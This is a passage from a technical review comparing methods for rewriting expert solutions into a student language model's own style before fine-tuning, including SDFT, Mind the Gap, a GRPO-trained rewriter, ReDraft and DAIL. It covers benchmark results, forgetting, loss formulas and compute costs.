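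| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Solved alone | −184.44 | −83.36 | +101.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rewritten | −280.64 | −259.44 | +21.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Solved alone | −193.01 | −127.67 | +65.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Rewritten | −341.57 | −303.44 | +38.13 |

Qwen's own solutions cut the log-probability deficit by 55%, while its rewrites for problems it failed cut it by only 8%. For Llama, the reductions were 34% and 11%. On these figures, rewriting hardly changed how probable the hard targets were. Zhao and colleagues' claim that rewriting effectively closes the gap therefore applies only to problems the student had solved on its own.

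Length could be distorting the comparison, because these figures are probably the summed log-probabilities discussed in the first section, and Zhao and colleagues don't report lengths. If the average expert solution to a hard problem had 400 tokens, its log-probability per token would be −0.70. A rewrite totaling −259.44 would average −0.43 per token if it had 600 tokens, which is a large improvement, but −0.70 if it had 370, which is no improvement. The rewriting prompt asks for a step-by-step explanation, so the rewrites are probably longer than the originals, and the sums probably understate the improvement per token.

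Zhang and colleagues use a measure that avoids the problem. For each token they add the entropy of the student's prediction to the token's log-probability:

φₜ = log p(yₜ) + H(pₜ)

The average of φ is zero for text that the student samples normally, whatever its length, and falls below zero for text from elsewhere. The entropy term accounts for positions where many continuations are reasonable. A token at p = 0.01 scores 0 if the student spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, but −4.55 if the student puts the remaining 0.99 on one other token.

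They applied it to problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed eight times. The student's unaided attempts at these problems, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, averaged +0.01 per token, while its rewrites with the answer in view averaged −0.11. The difference came from a small number of very unlikely tokens. In the rewrites, 2.3% of tokens scored below −5, against 0.6% in the unaided attempts. The reported accuracies suggest a set of only about 24 problems, but the result supports the view that rewrites of hard problems remain unlike the student's own text even after allowing for length. The result does not show how the rewrites compare with the original solutions.

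### The missing comparison

Rewriting the failed problems added 3.2 points once the solved problems had new targets, but Zhao and colleagues did not train a student with the failed problems left out. The gain could therefore come from removing expert solutions to which the student assigns low probability, from supplying better ones, or from both. If removal accounts for most of the gain, discarding the failed problems would work about as well and would avoid the second round of sampling.

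One result from Wu and colleagues shows that discarding can be a strong alternative to rewriting. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B generate four solutions to each of 100,000 problems, then trained it with DFT on the roughly 140,000 correct ones. The model averaged 35.4%, compared with 31.6% after DFT on expert solutions to every problem. It therefore did better without training on the problems it had failed, although it also had more examples and sometimes several solutions to the same problem.

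Zhang and colleagues come closer to running the missing test. Their student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attempted each problem in the DeepMath dataset once. The researchers then either dropped the problems it failed or rewrote them. The first column is an average over three competition benchmarks, and the second is an average over three more general mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | Competition | General mathematics |
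|---|---|---|
| None | 33.48 | 52.32 |
| Solved problems only | 33.88 | 52.79 |
| Solved problems, plus rewrites with the answer in view | 35.09 | 52.39 |
| Solved problems, plus hinted decoding | 36.63 | 53.42 |

Ordinary rewriting beat dropping by 1.2 points on the competition problems and lost by 0.4 on the others. Hinted decoding, their improved way of rewriting, beat dropping by 2.8 and 0.6 points. It combines two predictions for every token, one from a copy of the student that sees the answer and one from the student without it:

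log p_fused = (1 − λ) log p_informed + λ log p_unaided (before rescaling to sum to 1)

The factor λ rises from 0 to 1 with the entropy of the informed copy's prediction. The informed copy determines the token when its prediction is nearly certain, as at a decisive step in a calculation, and the unaided student determines it when that prediction is uncertain, usually because the choice affects only style. Using a fixed λ removed most or all of the benefit. The unaided student also writes the final answer after the reasoning ends, so faulty reasoning tends to produce a wrong answer, which the check can catch.

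Giving the unaided student more influence brings the text closer to the student's normal style but produces more errors. On the problems the student had failed eight times, rewrites with the answer in view were all correct. With moderate influence from the unaided student, 95.8% were correct and the average φ rose from −0.11 to −0.06. At the strongest setting, φ reached +0.05, about the level of the student's unaided attempts, but only 54.2% were correct.

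These results favor rewriting over dropping, but not decisively. A problem failed once is much easier on average than one failed ten times, and Zhang and colleagues kept only benchmarks on which at least two of their reinforcement learning baselines had improved. Their tables also give two different competition averages for ordinary SFT on this student, 30.1% and 15.1%.

The same question arises for the problems that rewriting cannot recover. Zhao and colleagues keep the expert's solutions for these problems, which made up 16% of the data for Qwen and 10% for Llama, and do not test dropping them. Wang and colleagues tested both options with their own rewriter and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Keeping the original solutions, which were the hardest quarter of the data, raised the mathematics score from 20.3% to 21.1% but lowered the score on general benchmarks from 43.7% to 43.2%.

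## Training a model to do the rewriting

SDFT and Mind the Gap rewrite with a fixed prompt that contains the original solution. Wang and colleagues object that the student is likely to produce the resulting text when given that prompt, but not necessarily when given only the question, as it is in SFT. In their example, a question about base-8 numbers, the original solution had an average loss of about 0.74 per token, and the student's own paraphrase had 0.63.

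A fixed prompt also tends to give every rewrite the same format and phrasing. Wang and colleagues therefore train the rewriter by reinforcement learning, with rewards for text that is correct, varied, and likely given only the question.

### The adapter and its rewards

The rewriter is the untrained student with a LoRA adapter, which limits how far it can drift from the student's way of writing. For each demonstration the rewriter samples ten candidates, and GRPO raises the probability of those whose reward is above the group's average. The reward is

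r = c · (1 + λ₁ · r_like + λ₂ · r_div)

where c is 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for an incorrect one, r_like rewards likelihood, r_div rewards diversity, and λ₁ and λ₂ are constants. The factor c is a gate, because an incorrect candidate earns nothing however natural it sounds. A candidate counts as correct if its final answer matches the original's and a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, accepts its reasoning.

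The likelihood reward starts from the candidate's average loss under the frozen student, with the original solution removed from the prompt:

ℓ(y) = −(1/n) Σₜ log p₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here n is the candidate's length in tokens. The reward compares this loss with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the losses of all correct candidates for the same question:

r_like(y) = 1 / (1 + e^((ℓ(y) − μ)/σ))

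Suppose three of the ten candidates are correct, with losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Then μ is 0.6 and σ is 0.163 (the population standard deviation), and the rewards based on these losses are about 0.77, 0.50 and 0.23. If λ₁ is 1 and we ignore diversity, the total rewards are 1.77, 1.50 and 1.23, while the seven incorrect candidates get 0. The group's average is 0.45, so GRPO reinforces all three correct candidates, the most likely one most strongly. GRPO penalizes a correct candidate for low likelihood only when nearly the whole group is correct.

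Losses of 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61 would produce the same three rewards, because the formula divides by the spread. The reward therefore ranks the candidates for one question but does not measure how close any of them is to the student's usual text.

For the diversity reward, an embedding model turns each correct candidate into a vector representing its meaning. The distance between two candidates is (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and D is the average distance over all pairs. A candidate's reward is the amount by which it raises D:

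r_div(y) = max(0, D(all correct candidates) − D(all except y))

If two candidates are near copies, 0.02 apart, and a third is 0.20 from both, D is 0.14. Removing the third candidate would lower D to 0.02, so that candidate gets the difference, 0.12. Removing either copy would raise D to 0.20, so each copy gets 0.

After training, the rewriter produces one rewrite for each demonstration in the student's training set, always choosing the most probable next token. If the rewrite fails the correctness check, the pipeline uses the fallback without trying again. Because the student sees only one rewrite per question, the diversity reward can affect the training data only indirectly, perhaps by keeping the rewriter from using one template for all questions.

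### Comparison with fixed prompts

Wang and colleagues drew 100,000 demonstrations from NuminaMath-CoT and OpenMathReasoning, a set of contest problems with solutions written by strong open models. They used half to train the rewriter and half to train three instruction-tuned students. Every rewriting method used the same correctness check, fallback rule and SFT settings. Each cell in the table gives the average over five mathematics benchmarks, then the average over three general benchmarks (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and AGIEval, a collection of standardized exams) with their mathematics questions removed.

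| Training | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.42 / 27.34 | 18.90 / 45.21 | 10.61 / 40.53 |
| SFT, original targets | 15.40 / 22.60 | 21.81 / 37.26 | 16.36 / 32.76 |
| SDFT | 13.80 / 23.80 | 19.84 / 40.32 | 13.77 / 35.36 |
| Mind the Gap | 12.92 / 24.41 | 20.30 / 40.44 | 14.60 / 34.43 |
| Trained rewriter | 15.10 / 25.92 | 21.12 / 43.17 | 16.47 / 37.55 |
| GRPO on the student, no demonstrations | 12.88 / 25.85 | 19.83 / 43.18 | 13.55 / 36.28 |

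Fixed-prompt rewriting reduced forgetting compared with SFT, but it also reduced the gain in mathematics. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, SFT raised the mathematics score by 2.9 points, SDFT by 0.9 and Mind the Gap by 1.4. The trained rewriter raised it by 2.2 points and lowered the score on the general benchmarks by 2.0, compared with drops of 8.0 under SFT and almost 5 under both fixed-prompt methods. Across the three student models, the trained rewriter kept at least three quarters of SFT's gain in mathematics and avoided 62–74% of its loss on the general benchmarks.

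These differences are larger than the variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues repeated the 3-billion-parameter comparison with several random seeds. On the general benchmarks, the trained rewriter averaged 44.02, compared with 37.28 for SFT and 40.43 for Mind the Gap. In mathematics, the trained rewriter averaged 21.65, compared with 21.79 for SFT and 20.31 for Mind the Gap. The standard errors for these methods on individual benchmarks were between 0.3 and 0.5.

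All three students here improved with SFT, whereas Zhao and colleagues' Llama student lost 4 points in mathematics when it trained on the original solutions. The model-written solutions from OpenMathReasoning may be easier to learn than those in NuminaMath-CoT. They may also be better than anything a small student writes, in which case the student would lose useful material by paraphrasing them.

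The Mind the Gap baseline is weaker than the original method. It seems to sample one unaided solution and one rewrite per problem instead of up to ten of each, and it uses ordinary SFT instead of DFT. The trained rewriter also learned from 50,000 demonstrations that the other methods never used. The student did not train directly on these demonstrations, but a fairer comparison would let the baselines use them in some way.

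The general benchmarks are all exams, so they do not show whether rewriting preserves safety training or the ability to hold open-ended conversations. Some of the apparent forgetting after SFT may also be due to answer format. The tests require the model to put the letter of its chosen option in a LaTeX box, and a student trained on mathematics solutions may box a value instead. That would not explain why the trained rewriter outperforms SDFT, since both use the same rewriting prompt and ask for the same boxed answer.

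### What each reward contributes

In experiments with the 3-billion-parameter Llama, Wang and colleagues removed the rewards one at a time. The yield is the share of rewrites that pass the correctness check.

| Rewriter's reward | Mathematics | General | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 21.12 | 43.17 | 75.0% |
| No likelihood reward | 20.73 | 39.37 | 74.6% |
| No diversity reward | 20.18 | 40.93 | 75.3% |
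| Correctness only | 20.07 | 39.23 | 78.3% |
| All three, without the gate | 19.52 | 42.96 | 71.6% |

The likelihood reward provides most of the protection against forgetting. Without it, the general score fell by 3.8 points, to below the score for SDFT, which does not train the rewriter. Rewarding correctness alone gave the highest yield but the worst general score, so fewer original solutions in the training set do not by themselves prevent forgetting.

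Removing the diversity reward lowered the mathematics score by 0.9 points, but more than half of that drop came from a single AMC 2023 question, worth 0.5 points on the five-benchmark average. The general score fell by 2.2 points, which is harder to attribute to chance and suggests that varied rewrites also help preserve older abilities.

In the version without the gate, incorrect candidates could still earn the likelihood and diversity rewards. The mathematics score fell most, to only 0.6 points above the untrained student's. Likelihood is a poor substitute for correctness, as a separate experiment shows. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite prompts, not targets, and selected the rewrites by the likelihood a teacher model assigned to the results. That likelihood had a correlation of −0.41 with whether the answer was correct.

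### Does the likelihood reward favour padding?

For the base-8 question, the trained rewriter's solution had a loss of about 0.44 per token, compared with 0.63 for the paraphrase. The solution is the longest of the three versions, although Wang and colleagues describe it as keeping only the essential steps. It has six numbered headings, begins by restating the question under "Understand the problem", and ends by repeating the answer.

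Ren and colleagues found that redundant text lowers the average loss per token. It does not make any difficult token easier to predict. If this rewrite has 1.7 times as many tokens as the original solution, the two full texts have about the same probability.

The same caution applies to the training curves. Students trained on the new rewrites had lower loss at both the start and end of training than students trained on other targets, even when the comparison with SDFT included only rewrites that had passed the check. But the rewriter was rewarded for low average loss, so this result shows that its training worked, not that its targets are better. The general scores are stronger evidence because the rewriter's reward did not include them. Counting the very improbable tokens that remain in each rewrite would help show whether padding explains the low averages.

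### Keeping or dropping the failures

The yield varied more with the size of the student than with the method.

| Student | SDFT | Mind the Gap | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.4% | 53.5% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.3% | 67.4% | 75.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.3% | 69.7% | 77.4% |

Training raised the yield by 7 to 9 points, but the smallest student still learned from the original solution to two questions in five.

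As the previous section reported, dropping these originals left 37,483 rewrites for training the 3-billion-parameter student. The student then scored 20.30 in mathematics and 43.70 on the general benchmarks, compared with 21.12 and 43.17 when the originals were kept as a fallback. If these scores are taken at face value, discarding the quarter of the data that the rewriter could not handle lost more than a third of the gain in mathematics and avoided about a quarter of the general loss. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower mathematics score to reduced coverage.

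The two training sets also differ in size, which could produce the same pattern. With two passes through the data in batches of 128, training takes about 781 updates with fallback and 586 without it. Fewer updates would normally mean less learning and less forgetting, whichever examples were missing. Dropping the same number of demonstrations at random would have shown whether it matters that the missing ones are difficult.

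Some of the reported scores may also be wrong. The student trained without fallback matches the Mind the Gap student to within 0.01 points on all five mathematics benchmarks, although they were trained on different data. This looks like a copying error, in which case the true mathematics score is unknown. The general scores are uncertain too. Most of the difference between the students trained with and without fallback comes from AGIEval, where they scored 37.55 and 38.75 respectively. An earlier version of the paper gives 38.75 for both, which would reduce the difference in the general average from 0.53 to 0.13.

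The experiment therefore provides weak evidence for keeping the originals and little evidence about discarding hard demonstrations in general. Even without fallback, the student trained on rewrites of every hard demonstration that passed the check, so the comparison covers only the remaining ones.

### Cost and reuse

Training the rewriter is by far the most expensive step. The table gives GPU-hours on A100 processors for the 3-billion-parameter student.

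| Method | Training the rewriter | Writing the targets | Training the student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| SDFT | 0 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Mind the Gap | 0 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| Trained rewriter | 38.2 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 45.5 |
| GRPO on the student | 0 | 0 | 33.4 | 33.4 |

The total is about eight times that of SFT. It is also a third more than that of training the student directly with GRPO, which preserved this student's general ability equally well but improved its mathematics less than half as much.

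A developer could use less compute by keeping the fixed prompt and sampling more rewrites. The 38.2 GPU-hours spent on training the rewriter would be enough to generate about 28 rewrites of every demonstration with SDFT's method, not counting the compute needed to check them. The developer could then discard the incorrect rewrites and, for each demonstration, keep the one that was most likely given the question alone. This would apply the same criteria without reinforcement learning, and it is the comparison most needed to justify training a rewriter.

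Training a rewriter is easier to justify if it also works on subjects it wasn't trained on. Wang and colleagues applied the rewriter trained on mathematics to demonstrations in logic and medicine, and compared it with rewriters trained for those subjects. The logic scores are averages over three benchmarks, and the medical score is from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Training (Llama-3.2-3B) | Logic / general | Medicine / general |
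|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 / 45.2 | 50.2 / 45.2 |
| SFT, original targets | 73.8 / 36.6 | 64.8 / 35.6 |
| SDFT | 68.8 / 39.4 | 58.5 / 38.4 |
| Mind the Gap | 68.1 / 39.7 | 61.9 / 39.2 |
| Rewriter trained on mathematics | 73.6 / 43.3 | 63.9 / 43.2 |
| Rewriter trained on the subject | 74.8 / 43.3 | 64.0 / 44.7 |

The mathematics rewriter came within a point of SFT on both new subjects and preserved much more general ability. Training a new rewriter for each subject added 1.2 points in logic and almost nothing in medicine, although the medical rewriter preserved general ability better. The adapter apparently learns mostly how this student phrases an explanation, which carries over between subjects. Reusing it takes about 7.3 GPU-hours per dataset of this size, only slightly more than SDFT. A different student would need its own adapter because the likelihood reward depends on that student's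 probabilities.

### The judge and other ways to reward a rewriter

The model that judges the reasoning helps set the reward during training and then decides which rewrites reach the student. If this unaudited judge tends to accept a certain kind of faulty argument, reinforcement learning will make that kind of argument more common, and the final check will let it through. This may partly explain why the trained rewriter had higher yields than the fixed prompts, since only the trained rewriter was optimised against the judge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks could bias rewrites towards whatever is easiest to verify. Having mathematicians grade a sample of the rewrites would show how serious the problem is.

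The method also depends on a stronger model in a way that the original SDFT did not. The student produces all the text, but DeepSeek-V3.2's assessments of reasoning quality influence which text the student learns to produce.

Other trained rewriters use different rewards. *ReAlign* (2025) trains a small reviser on preference data to improve the student's answers, then uses the improved answers in the student's own preference training. For pretraining text, *RePro* (2025) rewards a rewriter for raising a document's quality score and for preserving its meaning, structure and length. These faithfulness rewards cover the whole text, not only a final answer. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) adds a reward for the rewritten text's estimated influence on the model that will train on it. Influence is closer than likelihood to what a developer wants, because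 a model can assign text a high likelihood and learn nothing from it. The quality, faithfulness and influence rewards all rose together during training.

### Editing the student's own failed attempt

Another way to bring rewrites closer to the student's unprompted style doesn't require training a rewriter. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill*, have the student answer from the prompt alone and keep the answer if it is correct. If it is wrong, the student edits it while looking at an expert response, with instructions to preserve whatever is valid. Any text it keeps is text it wrote before seeing the solution. Revisions that pass a verifier become SFT targets, and the rest are dropped.

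The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images, at 3 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were counting objects, reading analog clocks and reassembling a shuffled picture. GPT-5.5 wrote the expert responses. For the smaller model, the median perplexity given the prompt was 5.33 for the expert responses, 1.62 for the revisions and 1.30 for the student's own failed attempts. In terms of average loss per token, revision closed about 84% of the gap between the expert's text and the student's.

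On the clock and picture tasks, where the untrained students were right at most 5.25% of the time, revision raised accuracy by an average of 79.4 points and SFT on the expert responses raised it by 73.8. Scores on eight older benchmarks fell by an average of 2.2 points with revision and 7.8 with SFT, about 3.5 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 11.3 times less forgetting also includes the counting task, where the students were already right about half the time and SFT caused much greater losses.

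The counting task allows a direct comparison between rewriting and discarding. Training only on the answers the student already got right raised accuracy by 1.0 point for the smaller model and 1.3 points for the larger. Adding revised versions of the failures raised it by 12.8 and 11.4 points. The second training set was also larger, but size alone seems unlikely to explain an about tenfold difference, since the extra examples were the ones the student had failed.

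Revising a failed attempt may also work better than guiding it token by token. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student to match a larger teacher's probabilities along the student's own attempts at mathematics problems it often failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted. They suggest that once an attempt contains an error, the teacher's predictions continue from the error instead of correcting it. The main test had 30 problems, and the untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7% when they repeated the test, so the evidence that accuracy fell is stronger than the evidence for how much it fell.

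ReDraft's standard revision instruction states the correct answer, which allows the same shortcuts as STaR's hints. The method's success with small students depends heavily on this hint. When Zhang and colleagues removed it but kept the expert response, the verifier accepted only 0.6% of the 3-billion-parameter model's clock revisions and 2.5% of its picture revisions. The acceptance rates were 17.2% and 18.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 99.5% and 96.8% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter model could hardly read the clocks unaided either, so it was the ability to use an expert's response that improved with size.

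## Expert solutions to problems the model never solves: DAIL

In most rewriting experiments, hard problems are a minority of the training set, and the student could solve some of them with more attempts. Mendes and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as *Didactic to Constructive*, trained only on very hard problems. In their method, distribution aligned imitation learning (DAIL), a copy of the student expands each expert solution into a longer trace. The student then trains on the trace with a loss that discourages it from copying unsound steps.

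The DAIL paper uses two small datasets. The first contains 417 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), selected from 903 set between 1985 and 2023 because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed them in all 32 attempts. Their solutions came from a community website, and the rewriter saw every available solution to a problem at once. The second dataset, used for the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, contains 669 olympiad problems with proofs from the website of a US team coach. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot use these problems because a proof has no final answer for a program to check.

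A developer who discarded all of these problems would be left with the untrained student, so comparing DAIL with that student directly tests rewriting against discarding.

### Expanding the expert's solution

The expansions fill in the steps that experts leave out. In one example, the expert uses the fact that an angle is acute without proving it, and the expansion adds the proof. A student trained on the original would learn to assert the fact when it needs to derive it.

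For Qwen2.5, prompting the rewriter was enough to produce useful expansions. The instructions were to reason as if solving the problem for the first time, derive every intermediate number and never mention the solution. The expansions were on average about four times as long as the originals.

The same approach worked less well with Qwen3. Mendes and colleagues found that its traces often cited the reference solution and contained fewer self-corrections, because the solution led the model to skip its usual checks. Similarly, in a trace from *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-4B accepts a claim "since the reference solution says this is the case". In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), a teacher with a private outline of the reasoning explicitly referred to it. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) found that students almost stopped writing out their thinking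 when the teacher's prompt lacked the model's own thinking trace, especially when the prompt contained an expert demonstration instead. According to *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026), students of such teachers may also mention answer keys that are absent from their own prompts.

For reasoning models, Mendes and colleagues therefore let two copies of the model write each trace together:

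1. The student, which sees only the problem, samples the next token.
2. An informed copy, which also sees the expert solution, computes the probability of that token.
3. If the probability is at least 0.8, the token stays. Otherwise the informed copy samples a replacement.

The threshold was chosen by testing 15 values. Thresholds of 0.99 and above produced more correct traces but brought back the citations. Compared with prompting alone, mixed decoding gave a higher pass@128 for Qwen3 and a slightly lower one for Qwen2.5.

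Taken literally, the published rule gives the student very little influence, because it accepts a proposed token only if the informed copy gives that token a probability of at least 0.8. If the informed copy gives a token 0.85 and the student gives it 0.6, the token appears with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.94, which is higher than under either model alone. Where the informed copy's most likely token has a probability of only 0.5, the rule rejects every proposal and the informed copy chooses the token. The student therefore cannot introduce a self-correction unless the informed copy already gives it a high probability. Hinted decoding, described earlier, instead lets the unaided student choose at uncertain positions. Either the code behind DAIL differs from the published rule, or mixed decoding helps Qwen3 mainly by making the sampling more predictable.

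Mendes and colleagues also cut Qwen3's traces off after 256 tokens, because complete traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens. As a result, Qwen3 trained on the opening of each argument but rarely on its conclusion.

### The contrastive loss

Expansions can contain the rationalization shortcuts described in the first section. In one trace, the model ignored the irrational part of a value it had derived in order to reach the correct answer. DAIL has no verifier to remove such traces. Instead, its loss compares the student with two frozen copies of the original model. The full copy receives the expert solution. The waypoint copy receives the final answer, if there is one, and a list of intermediate results that a script extracts from the solution. For the AIME problems, these results are only numbers. Because the waypoint copy receives the results without the steps between them, it tends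 to jump from one result to the next.

For each position t in the rewritten trace, the loss is

L = Σₜ [KL(p_S ‖ p_full) − γ · KL(p_S ‖ p_way)]

where p_S, p_full and p_way are the next-token probabilities of the student, the full copy and the waypoint copy, and γ is 0.1. The first term pulls the student towards the full copy, and the second pushes it away from the waypoint copy. The student learns to match probabilities along the trace and, unlike in SFT, never has to reproduce the trace's own tokens.

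A little algebra shows what the loss aims for. With the two copies fixed and γ below 1, it is smallest at each position when

p_S(v) ∝ [p_full(v) / p_way(v)^γ]^(1/(1−γ))

Suppose the next token either begins a derivation or states the known result. The full copy gives the result a probability of 0.3, and the waypoint copy gives it 0.9. A student that gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.087 − 0.1 × 0.511 = 0.036. The loss is lowest, at −0.114, when the student gives the result a probability of 0.23, a little below the full copy's 0.3. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.5 would lower the best probability to 0.02.

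The correction disappears when the two copies assign the same probability. If both give the result a probability of 0.9, the best value for the student is also 0.9, and the student learns the shortcut. The loss therefore discourages a shortcut only when the waypoint copy gives it a higher probability than the full copy does.

The loss also assumes that the full copy is a good guide. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) examined this assumption for on-policy self-distillation with Qwen3 models of three sizes. Giving the teachers worked solutions made them better at solving problems but did not reliably make their token-by-token guidance more sensitive to correctness.

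### Results with Qwen2.5

The table shows pass@1 followed by pass@128, in percent. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 olympiad problems with checkable answers, BeyondAIME has 100 problems modelled on the hardest AIME questions, and the last column combines the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. NuRL is a form of reinforcement learning that gives the model hints.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | BeyondAIME | AIME 2024–25 |
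|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 / 33.5 | 4.1 / 41.0 | 9.8 / 51.7 |
| GRPO on the 417 problems | 7.7 / 32.8 | 4.2 / 40.0 | 9.0 / 53.3 |
| GRPO, then NuRL | 8.0 / 30.8 | 3.3 / 36.0 | 11.0 / 46.7 |
| GRPO on over 40,000 other problems | 7.7 / 27.8 | 4.9 / 27.0 | 12.0 / 41.7 |
| DAIL | 6.4 / 37.8 | 4.3 / 46.0 | 8.8 / 63.3 |

With 128 attempts at each problem, the DAIL student solved 17, 5 and 7 more problems than the untrained model, a relative gain of 12–23%. Mendes and colleagues drew exactly 128 samples per problem, so one lucky sample is enough to count a problem as solved. DAIL also scored higher on pass@64, by 4.4, 7.9 and 10.4 points, and this measure is less sensitive to luck because it averages over many subsets of those samples.

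DAIL did not improve single-attempt accuracy (pass@1), which fell slightly on two of the three benchmarks. It overtook the untrained model only at four attempts on IMO-AnswerBench and eight on AIME. Its benefit therefore depends on having many attempts and a way to recognize a correct one. Sampling at a higher temperature can also raise pass@k, so Mendes and colleagues included the untrained model at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.2 among their baselines.

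Ordinary SFT on the expert solutions lowered the student's average score across the three benchmarks. Without DAIL, discarding these demonstrations would have been better than imitating them unchanged.

STaR's rationalization, in which the student sees only the final answer, also performed worse than the untrained model. Mendes and colleagues conclude that the student cannot construct a valid argument for such problems even when it knows the answer. *HEAL* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for a stronger teacher that sees the answer while repairing reasoning. The teacher's repairs can be plausible but invalid, and they may fail when a problem needs knowledge it lacks.

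### Reinforcement learning on the same problems

The student should learn nothing from GRPO on a problem it never solves, since every attempt earns the same reward. But if the student solves a problem 2% of the time, it has about an even chance of failing all 32 filtering attempts, which lets the problem through the filter. Over five passes of GRPO with 32 attempts each, the student then has a 96% chance of solving that problem at least once. Mendes and colleagues believe that the student overfitted to such rare successes. GRPO lowered pass@128 on two benchmarks and raised it on AIME by one problem.

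Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, ran a similar comparison on 738 problems, including some that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in 512 attempts. GRPO did not change the scores of either student model. SFT on the reference solutions lowered average accuracy on AIME 2025 from 50.3% to 43.1% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 66.9% to 65.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model. On-policy self-distillation, with the solution in the teacher's prompt, raised accuracy to 51.5% and 69.7%. Their own version of self-distillation, DistIL, also adjusts earlier tokens according to how well the student matches the teacher later in the answer, and it reached 55.3% and 71.1%.

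These gains are in average accuracy, which DAIL did not improve. Agrawal and colleagues report the best checkpoint from the first 100 training steps, which probably inflates the scores of every trained model, but SFT still scored below the untrained students. Mendes and colleagues had briefly tried an on-policy version of DAIL and found that its loss fell too slowly on their small dataset.

DAIL also takes little compute once the traces exist, about 0.1 hours on an H100 processor for each pass through the data. The paper reports 8.7 and 277.6 hours per pass for GRPO on the two datasets, but it appears to have swapped these figures, since it assigns the larger one to the set of 417 problems.

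### Imitating the same rewrites

To test DAIL's loss, Mendes and colleagues also trained students on the expanded solutions with ordinary SFT. These students did better than students trained with DAIL on the training problems but worse on the test benchmarks, at both pass@1 and pass@128. Students trained directly on the expert solutions showed the same pattern. Mendes and colleagues interpret this as evidence that SFT teaches students to reproduce shortcuts, which help on familiar problems but fail on new ones.

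The comparison changes two things at once, since DAIL replaces the trace's tokens with the full copy's probabilities and also adds the contrastive waypoint term. In a separate test on BeyondAIME that isolates the waypoint term, pass@128 was 41% without training, 44% when the student only matched the full copy's probabilities, and 46% with the complete loss. Matching probabilities thus accounts for three of the five points gained, and the waypoint term adds the other two, or two problems out of 100.

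The SFT students may also have trained for too long. All of the Qwen2.5 runs used five passes through the data, while Mendes and colleagues chose DAIL's γ based on pass@128 on another 100 AIME problems. Stopping SFT earlier might have reduced the overfitting, so shortcuts may not have caused all of it.

### Beyond competition mathematics

Mendes and colleagues trained more models on three tasks outside mathematics competitions, where GRPO could also learn. The first is to find the length of the shortest path through a small maze, and the second is to calculate how long rot takes to spread through a grid of oranges. The third, ToolAlpaca, tests how well a model calls software tools. The table again gives pass@1 and pass@128.

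| Task | Untrained | DAIL | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 13.5 / 96.0 | 20.6 / 100 | 43.5 / 48.0 |
| Oranges | 5.0 / 74.0 | 10.5 / 92.0 | 14.1 / 64.0 |
| ToolAlpaca | 57.7 / 75.0 | 58.6 / 76.5 | 64.5 / 67.6 |

DAIL improved single-attempt accuracy here, but GRPO improved it much more. DAIL's pass@128 on the puzzles probably overstates how well it solves them, because the answers are small whole numbers and a model can guess many different ones in 128 attempts. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions graded with a rubric, the overall score stayed at 0.16. Context awareness rose from 0.00 to 0.09, and instruction following fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

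To check for forgetting, Mendes and colleagues tested the mathematics students on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Mathematics training did little damage to their science performance. Qwen2.5's pass@1 rose from 34.1% to 35.1%, and Qwen3's changed by less than one point at every token limit. Qwen3's pass@128 rose by 1.4 to 3.1 points, but this mostly reflects how varied its answers are. GPQA is multiple choice, and a model picking one of four options at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 128 attempts.

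### Shorter reasoning, and students that are too weak

With Qwen3, the main benefit was shorter reasoning. Mendes and colleagues stopped the model after a fixed number of thinking tokens, between 512 and 4,096, and gave it up to 2,048 more to state an answer. The model trained with DAIL performed as well as the model without that training while using a quarter to half as many tokens. In an earlier version of this test, more than 10% of responses yielded no answer, so they repeated it with a prompt that forces the model to answer, and the gains remained.

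The DAIL paper attributes the efficiency to the directness of expert arguments. Training on 256-token openings may also have taught Qwen3 to start on the solution sooner, regardless of the argument's quality. All the limits are far below the length of reasoning Qwen3 can produce, so the results don't show whether DAIL makes it more accurate without a length limit.

The student must already be competent for the method to help. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained nothing on BeyondAIME, where its pass@1 fell from 0.64% to 0.47% and its pass@128 stayed at 24%. A Llama model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces improved from 15% to 29% with 1,024 thinking tokens and from 45% to 57% with 4,096. The first model's failure therefore seems to come from its weakness in mathematics rather than its model family. Smaller reasoning models gained less than those with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

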